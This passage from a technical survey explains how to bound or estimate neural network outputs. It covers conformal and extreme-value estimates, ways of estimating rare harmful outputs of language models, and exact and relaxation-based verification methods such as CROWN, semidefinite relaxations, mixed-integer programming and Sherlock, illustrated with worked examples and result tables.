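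This probability is an average over all the calibration sets the program might have drawn. With m = ℓ = 99 the average is 99%, but in about 13.5% of cases the interval covers less than 98% of outputs. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes this average guarantee from a stronger one that holds, with a stated confidence, for the set the program actually computed. If the program uses the largest distance, so that ℓ = m, the chance that the interval misses more than a share p of the outputs is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, the same formula as for plain sampling. A smaller ℓ gives a narrower interval but a weaker guarantee.

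Two verifiers in the 2026 competition, NNV and its successor n2v, include a conformal mode alongside their methods for exact proof. NNV's developers say the conformal mode scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. These guarantees also assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set, which isn't true when someone chooses inputs to cause a failure.

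### Estimating an extreme from the trend

Extreme value theory can be used to estimate values beyond the largest one in a sample. It describes the largest of many random draws, much as the central limit theorem describes their average. If the rescaled maxima of larger and larger batches approach a fixed distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. One of them, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper endpoint.

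Weng, Zhang and colleagues built a robustness score called CLEVER on this idea. Suppose a classifier's score for its chosen class exceeds the score for another class by g at the original image. If the gradient of this difference is never longer than L nearby, a change shorter than g/L can't raise the other class's score above the chosen class's. L is hard to find because it is itself a maximum over infinitely many inputs. CLEVER draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image and records the longest gradient in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these 500 lengths and uses the upper end of the fitted distribution as its estimate of L.

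If an attack succeeds with a change smaller than the CLEVER score, the score is wrong as a lower bound. When the attack aimed at the least likely class and changes were measured by Euclidean distance, this happened for 4% of images with two large image classifiers and for 25% with a third, Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small, but a stronger attack could expose more errors.

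Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The function rounds each input to one of 255 steps per unit, which hardly changes what the network does. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, so the gradients at random samples are almost surely all zero, and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, but replacing each jump with a steep ramp satisfies it, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling one as small as desired. Goodfellow added that rounding inside a computer can have the same effect unintentionally, and that CLEVER's score doesn't show when this has happened.

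Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is meant for designers who can see how the network works. A designer who knows about the staircase function can compute gradients as if it returned its input unchanged, since it nearly does. They tested this on a large image classifier with two transformations that hide gradients, rounding colours to 3 bits and JPEG compression. For the class the network ranked second, the average CLEVER score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with compression, so hiding the gradients no longer inflated the score.

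The reply covers only staircases that the designer knows about, so it doesn't answer the more general objection. A narrow region of steep slopes can also arise in training, where nobody would know to correct for it. The fitted curve depends entirely on the sampled gradients, so a good fit is no evidence about a region that the samples missed.

### Rare outputs of language models

For language models, researchers often ask how likely a bad output is instead of how extreme an output can get. If a bad output has a one-in-a-billion chance per question, a test of 1,000 questions will almost certainly miss it, but it could still appear when the model answers billions of questions.

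Wu and Hilton (2024) study a small version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They feed random text to language models with one, two or four layers and estimate how often a chosen token (a word or part of a word) gets the highest score. To find the correct probabilities, they run each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. They then select tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allow each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

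Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution, under which the model outputs the token more often, and correct for this by weighting each hit, meaning each input that produces the token. A hit that is 1,000 times more likely under the new distribution counts as 1/1,000 of a hit. One method uses gradients to choose, separately for each position, words that are more likely to produce the token. The other changes one position at a time in a random walk, so it can find words that work only in combination. The gradient method did better on smaller models, and the random walk did better on larger ones.

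The other two methods don't need an input that produces the token. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score, but was barely better than guessing a constant. The other splits the model's last internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. It can then pair the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion artificial ones. It came third, behind both kinds of importance sampling.

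Wu and Hilton still want methods that don't depend on search, and they give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. Yet the probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as a random number. Such an estimate doesn't provide an input that produces the output, which is a drawback when finding output ranges.

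*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out a weakness in this comparison. Importance sampling often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, which the original error measure can't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

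Parulekar and Liu use an error measure that accepts zeros and add a method called splitting. It starts with a population of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If half are kept in each of 20 rounds, the estimate is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The altered states follow a fitted distribution, so errors in the fit carry over to the estimate.

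The best method depends on how much each kind of error matters. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. The method that recombines internal states did better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to whole answers. It estimates how often a model whose words are sampled at random gives a harmful answer to a fixed question. Sampling from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

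Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory to predict how likely a model is to give a bad answer to the worst question it will face after release. For each test question, they measure the probability p of a bad answer and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, assuming that every tenfold increase in the number of questions raises the highest score by the same amount. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

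Both CLEVER and these forecasts extrapolate from the largest values in a sample, but a forecast is much easier to check. It predicts the worst result among a stated number of random questions, so Jones and colleagues could draw that many questions and compare the worst result with the forecast. CLEVER estimates the maximum over every point in a region, which no number of further samples can confirm.

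## How can one prove that no input gives a larger output?

Most proofs that no input gives a larger output use a relaxation or a limit on how fast the output can change. On the example network, the methods below give upper bounds from 6 down to the exact value, 2.

### Limits on how fast the output can change

A number K is a Lipschitz constant of a network if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·‖x − y‖

for all x and y in the input set. If no input is farther than r from a centre c, every output lies within K·r of f(c).

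The simplest way to find such a K is to multiply the norms of the layers. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can enlarge a change, and a ReLU never enlarges one. If we measure a change by its largest coordinate, the norm is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one unit. In the example network this sum is 2 for each ReLU and 3 for the output, so K = 2 × 3 = 6. The output at the centre is 0 and no input is more than 1 away, so the outer bound is [−6, 6].

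The product is too large because it assumes that all three ReLUs can rise at their full rate together, but raising x1 raises the inputs to the first two and lowers the input to the third. On every linear piece, the absolute values of the two slopes add up to at most 2, so K = 2 is also valid and gives [−2, 2], where the upper end is now exact. For a large network, however, the smallest valid K is itself hard to find.

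The product's usefulness depends heavily on how the network was trained. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several digit classifiers, two of which have identical layers. One was trained to keep its Lipschitz constant small, and its estimated constant was 1.14. Multiplying norms proved that 77.5% of its test images stay correctly classified under any change of Euclidean length up to 0.3. The other was trained normally and had an estimated constant of 1,132, and the product proved nothing even for changes of length up to 0.15. Keeping the constant small lowered accuracy on unaltered images, which was 87.5% for the first network and 98.5% for the second.

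A Lipschitz constant can also guide a search for the exact extreme. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, built a tool called DeepGO on this idea. With one input, each computed output f(y) limits the outputs near it, because f(x) ≤ f(y) + K·|x − y|. Together these limits form a saw-tooth line above the function. Between neighbouring points a and b, the line peaks at

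(f(a) + f(b))/2 + K·(b − a)/2.

The tool runs the network at the location of the highest peak, which replaces that peak with two lower ones. It repeats this until the highest peak is within a chosen tolerance of the best output found.

In the example network with x2 fixed at 0 and K = 2, the outputs at x1 = −1 and x1 = 1 are 1 and 2, so the peak between them has height 3.5, at x1 = 0.25. The output there is 0.5, and both new peaks have height 2, which equals the output at x1 = 1. Three runs of the network are therefore enough to prove that 2 is the maximum along this line.

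With several inputs, DeepGO nests these searches. Every value of x1 that it tries requires a search over x2, and so on. The errors of the levels only add up, but the total number of runs is the product of the runs at each level, so eight inputs at 20 runs per level would take about 26 billion runs. An adaptive scheme reduces this number by always continuing the most promising open search.

The number of ReLUs affects only how long each run takes. On six networks with two inputs, DeepGO took about 5 seconds on a laptop. According to published times, Sherlock, the tool of Dutta and colleagues, took 36 times as long on a stronger machine. Ruan and colleagues also analysed image classifiers with up to 19 layers, but let only eight pixels vary at a time. For one image of a zero, they report that the classifier's confidence stays between 74.36% and 99.98%.

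Those figures are weaker than proofs, because in practice DeepGO only estimates K. It takes the steepest slope between neighbouring sample points and multiplies it by a factor above 1. Ruan and colleagues argue that this estimate becomes large enough as the number of points goes to infinity, but the tool stops after a finite number. If a narrow spike lies between the points, the estimated K is too small and the saw-tooth line can pass below the true maximum.

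### Interval propagation

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, one layer at a time. For a linear step, it applies the box rule for linear models to the previous layer's limits. A ReLU turns the limits [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The calculation takes about as much computation as two runs of the network.

In the example network, the inputs to the ReLUs have limits [−2, 2], [−2, 2] and [−3, 1]. Adding the limits of their outputs gives the outer bound [0, 5] found earlier.

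Each limit is exact, and all of the slack comes from adding them, which ignores that the three ReLUs share the same two inputs. The first ReLU reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1). Their sum never exceeds 2, but adding their limits gives 4.

This kind of slack can grow exponentially with depth. Suppose a linear layer turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), and the inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1. Applying the layer twice gives (2·x1, 2·x2), so both outputs lie between −2 and 2. Interval propagation gives [−2, 2] after the first layer and [−4, 4] after the second. Every further pair of layers doubles the overestimate, so after 20 layers the interval is 1,024 times too wide. Designers can train networks for which interval propagation gives much tighter bounds, but on ordinary deep networks the bounds are usually too loose to settle a threshold question.

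### Merging units

Another way to simplify a network is to make it smaller. Prabhakar and Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, merge groups of units in the same layer and replace their fixed weights with intervals, each covering all the weights it replaces. When n units are merged, their outgoing weights must also be multiplied by n, since one unit now stands for n. Without this factor, merging two units that each output 1 would reduce their total from 2 to 1, and the result would not be an outer bound.

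Merging the first two ReLUs of the example network gives

2·ReLU(x1 + w·x2) + ReLU(−2·x1 − 1), with w anywhere between −1 and 1.

Averaging the results for w = 1 and w = −1 gives back the original network, so the new range must contain the old one. The new maximum is 4, at x1 = 1 and w·x2 = 1. This is a tighter bound than 5 because the merged unit and the third ReLU still share x1.

Prabhakar and Afzal find the output range of the merged network with an exact solver. They tested this on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 units, for which the solver returned no answer without merging. Increasing the number of merged units from 2 to 32 gave a tighter bound but took much longer. They grouped the units at random, and with only two merged units the upper bound varied by a factor of two between groupings. A good rule for grouping the units could therefore matter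 as much as the number of groups.

### A straight line above each ReLU

Linear relaxation keeps track of how the units depend on the inputs. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. The graph of the ReLU bends upwards, so the straight line joining its two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u), lies above it:

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

If l is at least 0, the ReLU equals z, and if u is at most 0, it equals 0, so neither case needs a relaxation.

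In the example network, the limits from interval propagation give

- ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1
- ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1
- ReLU(−2·x1 − 1) ≤ 0.25·(−2·x1 − 1) + 0.75 = 0.5 − 0.5·x1

The sum is 2.5 + 0.5·x1, which is at most 3 over the box. The two x2 terms cancel, which could not happen when each ReLU was bounded only by a pair of numbers.

For a minimum, or wherever a ReLU has a negative weight, we need a line below the ReLU instead. The line α·z works for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line and the lower lines 0 and z enclose a triangle, so researchers call this the triangle relaxation. Taking α = 0 for all three ReLUs of the example network proves that the output is at least 0, so the outer bound is [0, 3].

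### Working backwards from the output

In a deeper network, CROWN and similar methods apply these lines from the output back to the input. The output is a linear function of the last layer of ReLUs. To find an upper bound, the program replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each one that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. The result is a linear function of the previous layer. The program repeats this step until it reaches the input, where the box rule gives the upper bound. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) notes that Hölder's inequality gives the bound for other input sets. For balls, this is the dual-norm rule for linear models.

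The lines depend on the limits l and u of every ReLU, so loose limits in early layers loosen the limits in later ones. Suppose we add a ReLU to the example network to get ReLU(f(x) − 1), whose true maximum is 1. Interval propagation puts f(x) − 1 between −1 and 4, which bounds the new output by 4. With these limits, the line above the new ReLU is 0.8·f(x), and substituting f(x) ≤ 2.5 + 0.5·x1 gives at most 2.4. If we first run a backward pass for f(x) − 1, its limits narrow to [−1, 2] and the bound falls to 2. However, computing limits this way throughout a network with a million hidden units takes a backward pass for each unit.

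Akinwande and colleagues extend backward propagation to a controller that acts repeatedly on a physical system. They bound both the ReLUs and the equations of motion above and below by linear functions, so one calculation can span several time steps. This preserves information about how each state depends on the one before, which bounding each step separately would lose.

### Adjustable slopes

The best lower slope α depends on the rest of the network. For example, ReLU(x) − 0.5·x, the kind of expression that arises when we compare a network with a linear model, has a minimum of 0 for x between −1 and 1. Replacing the ReLU with α·x gives (α − 0.5)·x, whose minimum is −|α − 0.5|. This bound is −0.5 for both α = 0 and α = 1, while α = 0.5 gives the exact minimum.

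CROWN chooses each slope by a fixed rule. Its successor, α-CROWN, starts with slopes chosen this way and improves them by gradient ascent on the bound. It can adjust all the slopes together on a graphics processor, which makes it much faster than a general linear-programming solver on large networks.

The bound is valid no matter when the search stops, because the slopes are multipliers like those that proved the maximum of a linear model. The inequality ReLU(z) ≥ α·z is α times the constraint ReLU(z) ≥ z plus 1 − α times the constraint ReLU(z) ≥ 0. Any non-negative multipliers give a true inequality, so every feasible solution of the dual problem gives a valid bound (apart from rounding errors), and better multipliers only make it tighter. If a solver that works directly on the relaxed maximisation problem stops early, it may return a value below the relaxed maximum, which is not a proven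 bound on the network's output.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that many methods that had seemed different fit this scheme. Fast-Lin always uses a lower line parallel to the upper one, while CROWN and DeepPoly don't require the lines to be parallel. Another method, derived from the dual problem, does the same calculation as CROWN when it uses the same slopes.

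### Zonotopes and star sets

Some verifiers push a whole set of points forward through the network instead of working backwards. A zonotope is a set of the form

c + e_1·g_1 + … + e_k·g_k, with every e_i between −1 and 1,

where c is the centre and the g_i are fixed directions. A linear layer maps a zonotope to another zonotope exactly. Units that depend on the same input share the same e_i, so their common terms can cancel later.

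At a ReLU that can switch, the zonotope method uses two parallel lines and adds a new variable for the position between them. For the first ReLU of the example network, this gives 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e_1. Treating the other two in the same way and adding up gives

1.125 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·e_1 + 0.5·e_2 + 0.375·e_3,

which ranges over [−0.75, 3]. The upper end is the same as before, but the parallel lower lines make the minimum worse. In return, a single forward pass gives limits for every unit in the network.

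A star set has the same form, but its variables only have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities. It can therefore store all three sides of each triangle, which gives [0, 3] here. However, finding the limits of a unit requires solving a linear program instead of computing a sum.

### The limit of relaxing one unit at a time

Better slopes can't bring the example network's bound below 3. At the input (1, 0), the triangles allow the ReLUs to output 1.5, 1.5 and 0, although the true outputs are 1, 1 and 0. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a ReLU between its limits, so no other convex region for a single ReLU can exclude these values.

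Salman and colleagues call this the convex relaxation barrier. They also prove that taking the dual of the original problem instead of the relaxed one doesn't avoid the barrier, because the two duals have the same optimum. To see how much the barrier matters in practice, they solved the triangle relaxation exactly, using linear programs to find the limits of every hidden unit. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time, spread over 1,000 machines.

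The table shows the results for three digit classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. The error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under at least one allowed change. An attack gives only a lower limit on this share, and a relaxation gives only an upper limit.

| Training | Change per pixel | Attack: at least | Exact solver | Triangles, solved exactly: at most | Triangles, fast method: at most |
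|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For tight relaxations | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

Solving the relaxation exactly removed only a small part of the gap for the first two networks. A weak attack could explain some of the remaining gap, but not all of it. The exact solver proved that the normal network's error is at most 48.7%, even though it often reached its limit of one hour per image. At least 17 of the 65.7 percentage points therefore come from the triangles. The barrier hardly matters for the third network, whose training had rewarded tight bounds.

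*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) shows that a relaxation can get past the barrier without combining several ReLUs. The triangle treats a ReLU as a function of only the weighted sum z, but a ReLU is also a function of the separate inputs to that sum. For ReLU(x1 + x2), the upper side of the triangle is 1 + (x1 + x2)/2, which is the average of 1 + x1 and 1 + x2. Each of those is a valid upper bound by itself, so we can use the smaller of the two.

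With the same improvement for the second ReLU, the first two together are at most 2 and also at most 2 + 2·x1. Adding 0.5 − 0.5·x1 for the third gives a bound on the total that is largest at x1 = 0, where it equals 2.5. In the paper's experiments, a fast method based on such inequalities proved more than the best possible triangle method.

### Relaxing several units together

The first two ReLUs of the example network can't both be large, and a joint constraint can express this directly. Their separate upper lines add up to

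ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1 ≤ 2.

We can find the best constant for the right-hand side by checking the four on/off combinations. The left-hand side equals x1 when both are on, x2 when only the first is on, −x2 when only the second is on and −x1 when both are off. None of these exceeds 1 in the box, so the constant can be 1 instead of 2. Adding the third ReLU's line then gives f(x) ≤ 1.5 + 0.5·x1, which is at most 2. The input (1, 0.5) gives 2, so this is the largest output.

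Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, derive constraints this way for larger networks. The number of combinations makes this take a lot of computation. Their scheme has 4 patterns of coefficients for two units, 20 for three and 72 for four. They therefore choose only two or three units at a time, all from one layer, by estimating which units' relaxations loosen the output bound most. Every other unit keeps its own lines.

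They added the method to Marabou, a verifier that also splits problems into cases, and used it only for the first round of bounds. The test networks were small digit classifiers, such as one with eight layers of 100 units. For each query, they checked whether the outputs stay close to their original values when every pixel can change slightly, with a time limit of just under four hours.

| Networks | Queries | Solved with separate units | Solved with a few joint units | Solved with nearly all units joint |
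|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise-linear | 272 | 174 | 245 | 40 |
| With smooth functions or products | 72 | 28 | 56 | 54 |

Using a few joint constraints raised the number of solved queries from 202 to 301. The average time for a solved query fell from 751 to 619 seconds, even though the second average includes harder queries. Applying joint constraints almost everywhere gives tighter bounds in principle, but it usually used up the time limit. On the network with eight layers of 100 units, it solved none of 100 queries, while treating units separately solved 33 and using a few joint constraints solved 98.

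### Semidefinite relaxations

A ReLU's output y and input z satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y·(y − z) = 0. The last condition contains products of variables, which a linear program can't handle. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product of two variables with a new variable and arranges the new variables in a matrix. It requires that the square of any weighted sum, when computed from this matrix, is not negative, which links all the units at once. It does not require the new variables to equal the products they replace.

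For the example network, we can work out the result by hand. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the first two ReLUs add up to

x1 + (|x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2|)/2.

The squares of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 add up to 2·(x1² + x2²), which is at most 4. Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have absolute values that add up to at most 2√2, so the two ReLUs give at most x1 + √2. With the third ReLU included, the output is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The semidefinite relaxation gives exactly this value if it describes the box by x1² ≤ 1 and x2² ≤ 1.

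A doubly non-negative relaxation also requires the product of any two non-negative quantities to be non-negative. In the solution that gives 2.41, the variable for the product of 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 + x2) − (x1 + x2) is about −0.29, although neither factor can be negative. This requirement excludes that solution and so gives an upper bound below 2.41.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, compared this relaxation with exact answers on small random networks and found it exact in all but two cases. It is hard to use on larger networks because the number of matrix entries grows with the square of the number of units. A standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 units.

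To save memory, Zhang and colleagues write the matrix as the product of a matrix with only two columns and its transpose. On the smallest networks, with ten ReLUs, this method found the exact optimum in 95% of queries. Its running time also grew far more slowly with network size. But the smaller problem is no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum, whose value is not a valid bound. A separate calculation can certify that the optimum is global, but at present it is a semidefinite program as large as the original one, so the method does not yet save memory when a proof is needed.

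Chiu and colleagues instead use semidefinite constraints to improve backward propagation. They target inputs in a Euclidean ball, where interval methods do badly. For an image with 784 pixels, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, intersects the box for each layer with an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. This works poorly if the layer's weights squash and rotate the ball into a thin, tilted shape.

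The new method keeps the tilted shape and optimises the slopes for it. Requiring a large matrix to be positive semidefinite at every step would be too slow, so the method uses a simpler condition that guarantees the matrix is positive semidefinite. Any parameters that meet this condition give a valid bound.

The table shows the share of test images that each method proved would stay correctly classified, and the average time per image. The attack column gives an upper limit on the share that any method could prove. The number of ReLUs follows from the layer sizes.

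| Classifier | ReLUs | Attack limit | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training | 4,804 | 98% | 3% (2.3 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10.1 s) |
| Colour photographs, normal training | 6,244 | 75.5% | 5% (2.3 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21.1 s) |
| Digits, small Lipschitz constant | 48,064 | 84% | 0% (8.2 s) | 79.5% (32.7 s) | 82.5% (5.1 s) |

The largest network in the table has the smallest gap, so training matters more here than size. Splitting each problem into cases raised the first result from 69% to 86.5% and took 27 seconds per image. β-CROWN, which combines splitting with the older linear bounds, reached 29.5% in 109 seconds. These results are for Euclidean balls. Chiu and colleagues don't show a similar advantage for boxes, where α-CROWN is much stronger.

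### Smooth activations and attention

Linear bounds also work for the many networks that use smooth functions instead of ReLUs. The sigmoid, for example, bends upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. Where it bends upwards, a chord lies above the curve and a tangent below it. Where it bends downwards, the chord lies below and the tangent above. If the interval includes both parts, the program uses a line through one end point that touches the curve elsewhere, or a looser line. Attention layers, which language models use, are harder because they multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. If p is at most u_p and q is at least l_q, then (u_p − p)·(q − l_q) can't be negative, which gives the linear bound p·q ≤ u_p·q + l_q·p − u_p·l_q. The gap between the two sides can be as large as the product of the widths of the two ranges, so the bound is tight only if at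 least one range is narrow. Attention also uses softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to 1. Shmuel and Katz tested a small digit classifier with both products and softmax, though without attention layers. Bounding units separately solved 10 of 36 queries, and a few joint constraints solved 29. Joint constraints on nearly all units solved all 36, but took 6,485 seconds on average instead of 54.

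## How is the exact minimum or maximum found?

The triangle relaxation can't prove an upper bound below 3 for the example network, although the maximum is 2. Exact methods close such gaps by finding which ReLUs are on or off at the best input. They differ mainly in how many on/off combinations they must examine.

### Cutting the input set into linear pieces

One exact method passes the input set through the network layer by layer and cuts it wherever a ReLU switches. In the example network, the line x1 + x2 = 0 cuts the box in two, the line x1 − x2 = 0 cuts both halves, and the line x1 = −0.5 cuts three of the resulting four pieces, which gives the seven linear pieces found earlier. The network maps each piece linearly to a set of outputs. Together these sets make up the exact reachable set, which is the set of all outputs the network can produce from the input set. The tool ExactReach stores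 the pieces as polytopes, while NNV stores them as star sets, which are much faster to pass through a layer.

Solving one linear program per piece then gives the maximum. As Strong and colleagues point out, when a requirement has several inequalities, a verifier needs one linear program per piece for each inequality, so finding the maximum can take less work than answering the yes-or-no question. To identify the input that gives the maximum, a tool must record which part of the input set each piece came from as well as the output sets, but the number of pieces is still the bigger problem.

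### One whole-number variable per ReLU

A mixed-integer program describes all the pieces at once, without listing them. It is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take a ReLU with output y and input z, where z lies between l (below 0) and u (above 0). The encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

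If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z, and the first then requires z to be at least 0. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires z to be at most 0. So the ReLU is on when a = 1 and off when a = 0. The weights and biases add linear equations, the input set adds more inequalities, and the solver maximises the output subject to all of these constraints. A ReLU that stays on or stays off over the whole input set doesn't need this variable.

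The solver starts by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1. For a single ReLU, the four inequalities then describe exactly the triangle from the previous section, so the first upper bound for the example network is 3. If some a is a fraction in the solution, the solver makes two copies of the problem, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1, and solves both. It discards a copy if that copy's bound is no better than the best solution found so far in which every a is 0 or 1.

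### Why tight limits matter

The encoding is correct for any valid l and u. Using −M and M for every ReLU, with one large number M, would save effort but make the first bound much worse. The upper side of the triangle becomes y ≤ (z + M)/2. In the example network, the three ReLU inputs always add up to −1, so with M = 100 the first bound is (−1 + 300)/2 = 149.5 instead of 3. The solver can then discard hardly anything until it has fixed most of the variables.

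*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presents a verifier called MIPVerify. It first computes limits on each ReLU's input by interval propagation. It solves linear programs to tighten those limits only if the ReLU might still switch between active and inactive. The network must be piecewise linear, but it can include layers that take the maximum of several numbers, which the paper encodes in a similar way to ReLUs.

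On a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, where every pixel could change by up to 0.1, the full method took 3.5 seconds per image on average. Each part of the design made the method faster. Using linear programs for every limit, without trying intervals first, took 7.8 seconds. Computing the limits once for all possible images, instead of for the neighbourhood of each image, took 58 seconds per image plus about an hour of preparation. Replacing l and u with −M and M, where M was the larger of the two in absolute value, had the largest effect. It took 4,598 seconds per image, over 1,300 times as long as the full method.

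Tight limits also show that most ReLUs can't switch. The table gives per-image averages for four digit classifiers, again with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel.

| Training | ReLUs | ReLUs that might switch | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| For tight linear relaxations, large network | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| For tight linear relaxations, small network | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| On attacked images | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
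| For a tight semidefinite relaxation | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The network with the fewest ReLUs took the longest. Tjeng and colleagues found that the solving time depends much more on how many ReLUs might switch than on the total number of ReLUs. It also depends on how many wrong labels the solver can rule out from the limits alone. The solver ruled out more than six of the nine wrong labels this way for the first two networks, and none for the last.

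### Sherlock

A mixed-integer solver discards parts faster if it has a good witness early on. Sherlock, the tool that Dutta and colleagues built, gets its witnesses by local search and uses the solver only to escape from local maxima. To find an upper bound with tolerance δ, it works as follows:

1. Pick any allowed input.
2. Solve a linear program for the best input with the same activation pattern.
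3. The result usually lies on the edge of its linear piece. Move it slightly at random, so that the next step can use a neighbouring piece, and repeat step 2 until the output stops rising.
4. Let v be the best output so far. Ask the mixed-integer solver for any allowed input whose output is at least v + δ.
5. If there is one, continue from it at step 2. If not, report v + δ as the upper bound.

Each linear program crosses a whole linear piece at once, where ordinary gradient ascent might need many small steps.

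Suppose δ = 0.1 and the search starts at (−0.75, 0) in the example network, where the output is 0.5. The formula on this piece is −2·x1 − 1, so the linear program moves to x1 = −1 and the output rises to 1, the local maximum where gradient ascent stopped. Sherlock then searches for an input whose output is at least 1.1, and the solver might return (0.6, 0), where the output is 1.2. The formula there is 2·x1, so the next linear program moves to x1 = 1 and the output rises to 2. No input gives 2.1 or more, so the loop ends and Sherlock reports 2.1.

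The loop always ends because every "yes" from the solver raises the output by at least δ. If the search starts at an output v₀ and the true maximum is v*, the solver can answer "yes" at most (v* − v₀)/δ times. In the example, this limit is 15, but the search needed only one "yes". The final "no" proves that the maximum is below v + δ, and the witness shows that it is at least v. The reported bound is therefore never too low and at most δ too high, as the definition of the range estimation problem requires.

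Dutta and colleagues compared Sherlock with Reluplex, the solver by Katz and colleagues, on random networks with inputs between −1 and 1. They tested 100 networks of each kind and gave each tool 20 minutes per network. Reluplex only checks whether the output can pass a given threshold, so they used bisection to find the output range to within 0.01. They required Sherlock to find it to within 0.001.

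| Inputs | Hidden layers | Nonzero weights | Finished by Sherlock | Finished by Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 layers of 10 | 50% | 100 | 66 |
| 5 | 8 layers of 10 | 5% | 100 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 layers of 10 | 50% | 64 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 layers of 10 | 95% | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 layers of 50 | 5% | 99 | 32 |
| 10 | 5 layers of 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Many Reluplex runs stopped with an internal error before the time was up, so the comparison is less informative than it looks. These errors probably explain the second row, where Reluplex finished only three networks but took less than two seconds on each. The Sherlock column is more useful because it shows that the number of nonzero weights matters as much as the number of ReLUs, and that 250 densely connected ReLUs were too many for Sherlock.

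Trained networks with few inputs were easier. On a network with two inputs and 200 ReLUs in one layer, Sherlock took 2.4 seconds and Reluplex took 14 minutes. On a network with six layers of 250 ReLUs each, Sherlock took just under ten minutes, and Reluplex had returned no answer after an hour. Dutta and colleagues also let 50 pixels vary in the corner of an image of the digit 5. The classifier's score for "5" stayed between 9.62 and 13.4, while no other score exceeded 5.71, so no such change can alter the label.

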